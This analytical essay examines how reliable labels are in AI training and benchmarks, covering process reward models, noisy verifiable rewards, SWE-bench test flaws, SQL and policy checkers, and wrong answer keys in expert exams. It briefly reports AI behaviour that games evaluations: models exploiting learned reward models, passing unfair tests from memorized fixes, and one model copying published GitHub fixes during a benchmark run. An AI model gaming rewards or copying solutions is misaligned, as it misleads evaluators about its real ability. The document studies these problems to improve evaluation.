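Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared answer-trained and step-trained reward models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels. A language model then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and a reward model's scores determined which one to submit. The submitted answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with the answer-trained model and 14.1% with the step-trained one. Among solutions with the right answer, 4.4%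 contained a wrong step with the answer-trained model and 3.5% with the step-trained one.

The gap is small partly because the answer-trained model had apparently learned to judge steps. Although it was trained on answer labels, its predictions agreed with the step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the answer labels (77%).

Annotators found it much harder to judge solutions with the right answer. Their kappa was 0.915 for locating the first mistake in the training solutions, but only 0.34 for deciding whether a right-answer solution contained any mistake. The second kappa is lower partly because such mistakes are rare, as with the vets' dogs, and raw agreement was still 87%. But a kappa of 0.34 at that level of agreement implies that when one annotator found a mistake, the other did so only about 40% of the time.

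Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or more than ten labels per solution. The problems came mainly from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and a version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions.

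To keep annotators from spending time on obvious mistakes, the team mostly showed them convincing wrong solutions, meaning ones that reached the wrong answer but got high scores from the current reward model. The reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. The team retrained it between rounds and used the new version to choose the next batch. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions in a similar way made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions, although retraining between rounds brought no further gain. As a result of this selection, only about 14% of the labelled solutions in PRM800K reached the correct answer, so the dataset contains few cases like Julia's boat.

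For the test, the generator produced up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The solution that the step-trained model scored highest had the right answer for 78.2% of problems. The answer-trained model did only slightly better than picking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the step-trained model's top choice was right for 72.9% of questions, the answer-trained model's for 63.8% and the most common answer for 61.3%.

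These two reward models had trained on different solutions, and the answer-trained one had over ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, in which the large step-trained model labelled solutions for training smaller models, in place of annotators. When the solutions were identical, step labels still worked better than answer labels. This is good evidence that the labels themselves made the difference, at least for choosing right answers. Neither experiment measured how often the chosen solutions were free of mistakes.

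Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the DeepMind study mainly to the number of labels. In their experiments, a few step labels did about as well as many answer labels, and step labels gained an advantage as their number grew. The difficulty of the problems probably matters too, because a school word problem takes only a few steps, so an answer label leaves less doubt about where a solution went wrong.

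### What makes a step correct

PRM800K's annotators could label a step positive, neutral or negative. Under their instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check but makes no progress, such as one that only restates the question. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress. Elsewhere the paper describes neutral differently, as a label for ambiguous steps, including "subtly misleading" ones. Counting neutral steps as positive gave the 78.2% result, and counting them as negative gave 77.4%, so the way they were counted had little effect.

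A step's usefulness is hard to label consistently. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information before answering, compares its automatic labels with a leading model's judgements. Agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added "new useful information".

Steps that follow a mistake are also hard to label. If a solution wrongly concludes that x = 2 and then doubles it to get 4, the doubling is valid but its result is wrong. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues mostly stopped labelling there, partly to save effort. Other researchers allow a later step to be labelled correct, since it may not depend on the faulty one.

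*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) tries to settle such questions with a formal definition, under which the final answer is right if every step is correct and wrong if any step is incorrect. This is convenient for proofs, but because the boat solution ends with the right number, the definition would make all of its steps correct and so exclude the kind of mistake that step labels are supposed to catch.

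Solutions also leave steps out. In another of the DeepMind examples, a shopper buys eight boxes of cereal one week and four the week before, and the model states that the difference is four without writing the subtraction. Few readers would object to that, but a similar jump in an Olympiad proof might skip all of the hard part. PRM800K's instructions tell annotators to accept only calculations that a reader can check easily. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step labels to other subjects, calls for a "BAD" label if checking a step takes extensive effort. Under both rules, a true step can get a bad label because it skips too much for the annotator to check easily.

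### Experts looking for the first mistake

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asks only for the first mistake in a solution, which avoids the question of how to label later steps. Its 3,400 solutions were written by 12 open-weight models, mostly for competition problems. A missing justification counts as a mistake if it affects the solution's validity. Some models broke their solutions into many short lines and others into a few long paragraphs, so the researchers first had another model divide all of them into comparable steps.

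ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but hesitated when they didn't know how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total. ProcessBench therefore leaves out many of the solutions its experts found hardest to agree on.

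Among the remaining solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a mistake rose steeply with difficulty:

| Source of problems | Right answer but faulty reasoning |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 51.8% |

These figures come from 2024 models, and today's models may make fewer such mistakes. But the figures show that a right answer can be weak evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems, where step labels also cost the most.

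### Labels from repeated attempts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with an automatic procedure:

1. Take a solution up to the step in question.
2. Have a model finish it several times from there.
3. Count how many of the continuations reach the answer in the key.

The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is "correct" if at least one does. Suppose a model continues the boat solution eight times from the second step, and six continuations end with 16. The soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is "correct". From the faulty third step, perhaps only one continuation of eight ends with 16, because that continuation does not use the mistaken line. The soft label drops to 0.125, but the hard label is still "correct".

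More continuations make this kind of error more common. If a model has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, at least one of four continuations will succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time. Fewer continuations make the opposite error more common, where a correct step is labelled wrong. If the model has only a 20% chance of finishing a hard problem from a correct step, four continuations will all fail 41% of the time, compared with 17% for eight.

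Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels based on four continuations were right for 86% of them. Accuracy fell when more continuations were used, apparently because of false positives. On MATH problems, their reward model still outperformed one trained on PRM800K. They suggest that this was because their dataset was four times as large, and because PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4 and looked different from those of the models they were testing.

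The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a model that corrects its own mistakes makes faulty steps look better than they are. A stronger model may therefore mark fewer correct steps as wrong but miss more of the steps that are wrong.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, compared sources of labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on solutions that contain a mistake with accuracy on solutions that don't, so a model that never finds a mistake scores zero. The last column shows how often the reward model picked a correct answer from eight solutions, averaged over seven tests.

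| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judgements by a larger Qwen model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding mistakes, even though there were the fewest of them. In the last column, the ranking of Qwen's two sources and the human labels is reversed, and no reward model beat a simple majority vote (66.2%). Picking the best of eight counts only final answers, so a reward model gets no credit for rejecting a solution like the one about the boat. In ProcessBench solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the mistake 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human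 labels.

The fairest comparison in the table is between the two middle rows, which used the same solutions. PRM800K's solutions came from a different model. Its annotators also stopped at the first mistake, much as ProcessBench's did, which may have helped the model trained on PRM800K. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only solutions where the labels from continuations and from the larger model agreed on where the first mistake was. Training on these solutions, about 40% of the data, worked about as well as training on all the larger model's labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) again found that human or other detailed step labels mattered particularly for ProcessBench.

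### Training on answers that a program can check

In 2025, many developers turned to a method that needs no step labels, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes a group of solutions to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. In a common version, training then weights each solution by

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

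R is the solution's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one has a weight of −0.58. Training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

The method takes little work once there is an answer key. It also removes the learned reward model, which the model in training can exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that step-trained reward models bring back this weakness, along with the need for step labels. The drawback of the method is that the boat solution would earn full reward. Zheng and colleagues measured how often right answers rest on faulty reasoning, and they regard their results as showing a limitation of such training.

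The method also depends on the answer key being right, and even the keys of expert benchmarks such as FrontierMath contain errors, as a later section describes. Some early results suggested that such errors hardly matter. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined two of these results. In the first, Shao and colleagues found that a model trained entirely on supposedly wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on right answers on a set of 500 MATH problems. They thought training mostly brought out reasoning patterns the model had learned earlier. In the second, Lv and colleagues found large gains even when the training program reversed up to 40% of rewards at random.

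Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in the first study and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checking program hadn't recognised the same answer in another format. With the help of GPT-5 Pro, they removed 16.4% of the data and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. On the MATH problems, accuracy was now 9% lower than with correct keys, and on two sets of competition problems it was 8.5% to 10% lower. Accuracy was no better than when the model earned rewards just for putting its answer in the required box.

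That last result partly supports the original explanation, since a model can evidently improve without any information about which answers are right. But Zhu and Kang found that the improvement is much smaller than with correct keys. The loss also grew gradually, from 1.5% with a tenth of the keys wrong to 9.8% with all of them wrong, so a few errors in a large set probably do limited harm.

The type of error also matters. If a checker reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, right answers still earn the reward 60% of the time and wrong ones 40%, so training moves slowly in the right direction. A wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time. Most of Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were mistakes the model had made, so it was likely to repeat them and be rewarded. When they used random numbers as keys, the model was worse after training than before. A random key rarely matches anything, but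 by the formula above, a single accidental match among 16 solutions has a weight of 3.87, which may explain some of the decline.

Zhu and Kang also tested real annotation errors, using BIRD, a dataset of questions that a model must turn into database queries. They checked 600 examples and corrected the 372 (62%) that contained errors. Across five models, training on the original versions gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. They also tested five modified training algorithms on mathematics problems with half the answer keys wrong, and none made up for the errors.

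Programming has a further problem, because tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls noisy rewards particularly severe there and asks whether learning collapses beyond some level of noise. The arithmetic of random errors suggests one such level, where a checker rewards wrong programs as often as right ones and its rewards therefore contain no information about which are right. If it rewards wrong programs more often, training favours them.

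### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker examines every step and needs no answer key. In Lean, the best-known example, a mathematician or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the assumptions and earlier steps. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) illustrates such reasoning with a proof that if A is true, then B implies A. The proof assumes A, then assumes B, and A still holds. Nobody has to judge whether a skipped step is acceptable, because the program either fills the gap by its own rules or rejects the proof. Developers can also use the checker's results as training labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites 2026 work by Kamoi and colleagues that trains step judges with formal verification tools instead of human annotators.

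But the checker can't verify that the formal statement says what its author meant. One ProcessBench problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that the cosine of n degrees equals the cosine of 568 degrees. The answer is 152. Lean's standard cosine function works in radians, so if someone copies the numbers without converting them, Lean would accept a valid proof that no such n exists. An impossible assumption can be even worse, because it allows any conclusion to be proved. For example, no even prime is greater than 2, so any statement that begins "let n be an even prime greater than 2" can be proved.

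Someone who understands the original problem therefore still has to compare it with the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually far less work than checking every line of a long proof, but it again requires human judgement about meaning, and two careful readers can disagree when the original wording is vague.

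## SWE-bench: software tests as the standard of correctness

A program can rarely check a repair to a large piece of software as completely as Lean checks a proof. Developers instead use tests, short programs that run the software on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses such tests as its labels. A model's repair counts as correct if it passes them, without anyone reading it.

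### How a repaired fault becomes a task

Each task starts from a fault that someone reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that the project's developers later fixed. The original tasks came from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests attached to each task. One set fails on the old code and must pass after the repair. The other passes on the old code and must still pass afterwards, which shows that the repair hasn't broken anything else those tests cover.

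The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A program applies the patch and runs both sets of tests, and the patch must pass every one.

The developers wrote most of the new tests to check their own fix, not every other fix that would work. The tests can therefore reject a correct patch because it differs from the developers' fix. They can also accept a wrong patch if they don't include any input on which it fails.

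### SWE-bench Verified and the audit of its hardest problems

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the original problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests, with three developers on each problem. The 500 problems that passed became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies soon adopted as a standard measure of coding ability. The research group Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the Verified problems were flawed, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted every original fix. But a maintainer can accept a good fix even if its tests would unfairly reject other correct fixes.

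In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems caused the remaining failures. It chose the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The review found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, accepting only one way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, they were too wide, checking for behaviour the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

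The problem pylint-4551 has narrow tests. The task is to make a diagram-drawing tool show the types that programmers have declared in their code. The developers' fix included a new helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. That name does not appear in the problem description, so a patch that draws the diagrams correctly with a differently named function fails before the tests start.

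The problem sympy-18199 has wide tests. It concerns a function that finds whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the description, the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, if a is 289 and p is 17, zero is a solution because both 0 and 289 are multiples of 17. But the developers fixed this fault and two others in one change, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the fault described and failed on the other two.

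### From the hardest problems to the whole set

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. An unfair test can cause a failure, so problems with unfair tests should be more common in that group than elsewhere. The audit found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimated the rate of over-strict problems in the whole set by giving two AI models each problem's description and tests, and asking whether every correct fix by a competent developer who had seen only the description would pass. A problem counted as over-strict if both models answered no. On problems that people had already judged, this method caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 problems in Verified (23%).

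This is a looser criterion than "broken", because it includes problems even if most developers would happen to make the choice the tests expect. The top 30 entries on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged problems and 88% of the others.

Aggarwal and Hu then had an AI model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Counting all the passing patches as correct would add 33 to 60 solved problems to each of the top 30 entries.

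The true gain is probably smaller, because loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had previously failed now passed. Most of these patches came from five problems. In four of them, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original tests had covered.

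### Tests that accept wrong patches

Weak tests inflate scores. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write extra tests and found 26 problems in Verified whose original tests were insufficient. It also found errors in the program that reads the test results. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a 2026 study that added tests designed to catch plausible but wrong patches. The added tests rejected about 20% of the patches from 30 leading entries that the original tests had accepted.

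Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected patches can partly cancel out in a total score. By Aggarwal and Hu's figures, a top-30 entry solves about 373 of the 500 problems on average. If 20% of those patches are wrong, the entry gets undeserved credit for about 75 problems, while over-strict tests deny it credit for up to 60. Its total score could then be roughly right even though the tests misclassified many patches.

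Maintainers judge patches on more than whether they pass the tests. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers whether they would accept AI-written patches into their projects. According to the news site The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches. METR found that they would reject roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after it adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

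METR's result is good evidence that passing the tests doesn't make a patch ready to use, but weaker evidence about how often the tests accept a patch that doesn't work. Maintainers also reject working code that is badly written, so the rejected half of the passing patches may include some that fix the fault. The AI agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their patches after criticism, as a human contributor normally would.

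### Passing an unfair test from memory

The projects in SWE-bench are public, so their fixes can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each problem in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, reproduced one fix when given only the problem's ID.

A model that has memorized a fix can pass even an unfair test. The tests for django-14725 require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, a web framework, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

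Such successes make faulty labels harder to notice, because a problem that some models solve looks hard but fair, and people are more likely to suspect one that no model can solve. OpenAI's own audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it could have missed unfair tests that o3 usually passed. Unfair tests also give a model that remembers the fix a higher score than one that works out a valid alternative.

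A model that passes an unfair test may have memorized the answer, but it may also have guessed the expected detail or inferred it from the surrounding code.

### SWE-Bench Pro, judged by engineers and by AI agents

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released the previous September. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects, and 731 of the problems are public. People had added written requirements to the original reports, which should have reduced the number of unstated demands. OpenAI had also found fewer signs that models had memorized the fixes.

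OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specifies one space, but the hidden test requires two.

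An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed them in two ways. In one review, AI agents repeatedly read the project's code, ran tests and studied models' failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task from the description, the tests and the developers' fix before they could consult the filter's analysis.

| | AI agents and a researcher | Engineers |
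|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all tasks with tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers were also more likely than the agents to give a task several labels. In 74% of cases, the engineers' labels overlapped with the types of flaw that the agents reported. The two groups differed most on weak tests, perhaps because the agents investigated models' failures and a weak test seldom causes a model to fail.

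These totals don't show how often the two reviews agreed. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks. If the engineers' 249 broken tasks included all 200 that the agents flagged, the reviews agreed on 83% of the 286 tasks. With the smallest possible overlap, they agreed on 57%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher. Aggarwal and Hu's two AI judges read every public task and flagged 35% as over-strict, although nobody has measured how often the judges wrongly flag tasks in Pro.

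OpenAI had a stake in the outcome of its audit. One of its models rose from 65 to 76 points when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro in its coding index in mid-June. But the firm had its own reason for dropping Pro: some models had copied fixes from the projects' stored history. Pro's makers also found many defects in their own review.

### The makers' revision

In October 2026, Scale AI and Reflection AI released a new version of the public tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, cite OpenAI's estimate without disputing it. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642.

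| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little, or the wrong details | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading program or setup | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 tasks, or 66%, is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to make a script run the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. Many of those tasks may have given correct verdicts most of the time.

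AI agents again helped find the defects. In the last round of audits, they flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers checked every flag. The engineers left 45 of these tasks alone because the flags were wrong. The agents' most common mistake was claiming that the instructions gave away the solution.

When a test checked for unstated behaviour, the engineers added the behaviour to the instructions and left the test unchanged. In one task, models had to report the name of a Mac application whose own name was unreadable. The instructions led them to answer "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No model setup had passed before the engineers specified that the ".app" ending should be removed. Afterwards, all five systems the researchers compared passed. If a test checked how the developers had written their fix, the engineers removed the task, because stating the requirement would have revealed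 the fix.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix, then wrote a solution from the revised instructions. The team kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is stronger evidence than another reading of the task, because someone in the same position as the model has tested the label. It doesn't show that every other correct solution would pass, or that the tests would reject incorrect ones.

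Dan and colleagues also cut off the models' internet access. One leading model had solved 351 tasks by copying published fixes from GitHub, and it solved only 237 of them once GitHub was blocked.

Claude Opus 5, the best system, solves 99.4% of the revised tasks and fails only four. Many of the failures on the old version were probably due to flaws in the tasks. However, fuller instructions also make the tasks easier, and the models may still have memorized public fixes during training. The new version is hardly useful for ranking the strongest models, though weaker systems score as low as 87.2%.

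### Database queries

Developers also run programs to label answers in text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query. The usual check runs the model's query and a reference query on one database and compares the results. Suppose the question is who earns more than £50,000. A query for people who earn at least £50,000 is wrong, but it returns the same names if nobody earns exactly that amount. A stricter check runs both queries on several databases built to expose such differences.

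In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had two SQL experts judge two models' answers without knowing either check's verdict. Where the experts agreed, each check matched them on only 74% to 80% of answers. Among answers that the stricter check accepted, the experts considered 18% wrong for one model and 15% for the other. Among those it rejected, they considered only about 37% and 36% wrong. Some of the mistaken rejections came from vague questions or errors in the reference queries. The researchers estimate that 17.5% of the 508 questions have a defective reference query.

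These errors matter when a company relies on the labels to limit risk. Liu and colleagues used the single-database labels to set a rule for when a model should decline to answer, so that it would answer at most 10% of questions wrongly. The experts judged the actual error rates to be 20.0% and 17.2%.

### Decisions under written policies

A reference program can also implement rules incorrectly. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks in which models apply tax rules, company policies or similar texts to particular cases. On one tax form, the taxpayer must subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The reference program kept the negative number, so in one case its answer was a $387 refund instead of a $703 tax bill. Correcting this step changed 27 of 300 reference answers.

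In another tax benchmark, the main problem was the scoring program rather than the reference answers. The program deleted decimal points, so it read a model's answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected it. It also rejected every answer of zero, even when zero was correct. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults, the number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91 for the three models they tested.

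Other checks were too lenient. In a simulated office task, an agent must tell each manager what some equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. The scoring program checked only the cost, so a reply with the right cost but the wrong conclusion about the budget got full marks. A reference program can also reach an accepted answer by faulty steps, as the solution to the leaking-boat problem did. One program counted a taxpayer's father twice and left out the taxpayer, which still gave the right total for exemptions.

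Xiao and Cai chose the benchmarks and many of the cases deliberately, so their findings don't show how common such errors are. They also tested what happens when a benchmark gives models its reference answers as solved steps in a later task. In 69 bankruptcy cases they adapted for this test, Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave 50 accepted answers with the published amounts, 68 with recalculated amounts and 69 with no amounts. The two other models' results changed much less when the amounts were corrected, but they also gave 69 accepted answers when they had to work everything out themselves.

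## Expert exams: answer keys that turned out to be wrong

Many benchmarks work like written exams. Experts write the questions and an answer key, and a program or another model compares the tested model's answers with the key. If the key is wrong, the grader rejects correct answers, as over-strict tests do in SWE-bench.

MMLU, a 2020 set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, is the best-known early example of an exam with a faulty answer key. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Gema and colleagues re-checked part of it and estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contain an error. These errors mattered little while models failed many of the questions, but by early 2025 the leading models scored above 90%. A model that knew every answer would have scored only about 93.5% if it never matched a faulty key. Developers responded by writing harder exams, but the answers to those are also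 harder to check.

### Writing questions that models fail

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

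Before a contributor could submit a question, several leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, tried to answer it. Questions with a short exact answer went forward only if every model failed. For multiple-choice questions, one model was allowed to succeed, since it might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions, and a second round of review selected the final set. But reviewers did not have to fully verify a worked solution if that would take more than five minutes. After publication, the organisers invited the public to report errors and had students solve a sample of the questions. The models tested for the paper scored between 2.7% and 13.4%.

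### How the filter collects wrong keys

A model can fail a question because it is hard or because the key is wrong, and the question passes the filter either way. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, and that no model happened to give the same wrong answer as the key. All 3,500 of those questions would pass. The other 9,500 that passed would be the one in seven that the models failed among the 66,500 questions with correct keys. Of the 13,000 questions that passed, 3,500, or 27%, would have wrong keys.

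In general, if a share e of the original keys is wrong and models fail a share f of the correctly keyed questions, the share of wrong keys after the filter is

e / (e + (1 − e)f)

As models improve, f falls and a larger share of the questions that pass have wrong keys. If models failed only one correctly keyed question in 20, that share would be 51%.

The 5% in this example is invented, and some of the real attempts were probably repeated tries at the same question. A contributor who keeps rewriting a question until the models fail may stop at a version that is ambiguous rather than hard. Expert review can remove wrong keys, but only if reviewers work out the answers themselves, and the five-minute limit often meant they weren't required to.

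One question asks which noble gas made up the smallest percentage of all terrestrial matter in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of it. Oganesson may also be neither a gas nor noble, and published figures for the noble gases in terrestrial matter leave it out.

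### Why estimates of the error rate differ

In July 2025, FutureHouse used outside experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder reported that nearly 29% of the answers were wrong (*Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that published research supported about half of the answers, while about 20% depended on interpretation.

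The exam's makers ran their own audits. They had experts check 200 questions, removed or revised questions with the kinds of problems the experts found, and then had a new sample of 200 checked. They also separately reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions.

| Check | Subjects | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry, biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
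| Makers | All | Experts still disagree after the author's reply | 15.4% |
| Makers | Biology, chemistry, health | Experts still disagree after review by several people | 18% |
| Makers | Biology, chemistry, health | One expert disagrees | 25% |

With a sample of 200, the 15.4% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The last two rows come from the same review, so the seven-point difference between them is due entirely to the rule for counting disagreement. Different rules probably also explain much of the gap between FutureHouse's estimate and the exam makers'.

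Both rules are defensible. Phan and colleagues report that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, so a literature search may not find the answer. But contributors had a reason to defend questions that had earned them money or co-authorship, and a reviewer may give way to a confident contributor who is wrong. The 18% could therefore be too low, while the 29% may include some correct answers that the literature doesn't support.

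In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several models also tried each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They confirmed 668 questions as written. Two independent teams proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable, and the in-house experts chose or combined these corrections, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

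More than 27% of the original questions were usable, because some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and others corrected notation. Each model's gain on the whole set was about a quarter of its gain on questions whose wording or answer had changed, which implies that such questions make up about a quarter of the set. Some questions in the uncertain group may also be good. That group is large partly because the team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts could settle the answer.

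### What wrong keys do to a score

If a share e of the keys is wrong, a model's expected score is

S = (1 − e)a + em

where a is the share of questions the model really answers correctly and m is the chance that its answer matches a wrong key. The formula assumes that the model would do equally well on questions with right and wrong keys.

Suppose that 20% of the keys are wrong, and that two models really answer 90% and 80% of questions correctly. If neither ever matches a wrong key, they score 72% and 64%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to eight. It shrinks further if some wrong answers match wrong keys, because the weaker model gives more wrong answers. If half of each model's wrong answers to the questions with wrong keys match those keys, the stronger model matches 5% of the wrong keys and the weaker one 10%. They then score 73% and 66%, a gap of seven points.

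The models rank in the same order in both cases, but the order can change if one model is unusually good at reproducing the wrong keys, as the classifiers trained on ImageNet were.

By this formula, correcting the keys should widen the gaps between models. In HLE-Verified, the scores of all seven models in the results table rose by 8 to 11.5 points, and no model overtook another. But the gap between the first and the last narrowed slightly, from 20.5 to 19.2 points, probably because the faulty questions were easier than the rest. Grok 4.1, the weakest model, answered 43% of the revised questions correctly after the corrections, but only 29% of the whole set. The filter would produce this difference, since a wrong key lets an easy question pass as a hard one. Other explanations are possible, because the whole set may still contain faulty questions among the uncertain ones, and AI models proposed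 some of the corrections, which may have favoured answers that models tend to give.

Wrong keys also distort measures of overconfidence. Phan and colleagues asked models how sure they were of each answer and found that the models' confidence far exceeded their accuracy. Calibration error measures this gap. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues revised, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. In many of these cases, the model had confidently given a right answer that the original key marked wrong.

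### FrontierMath

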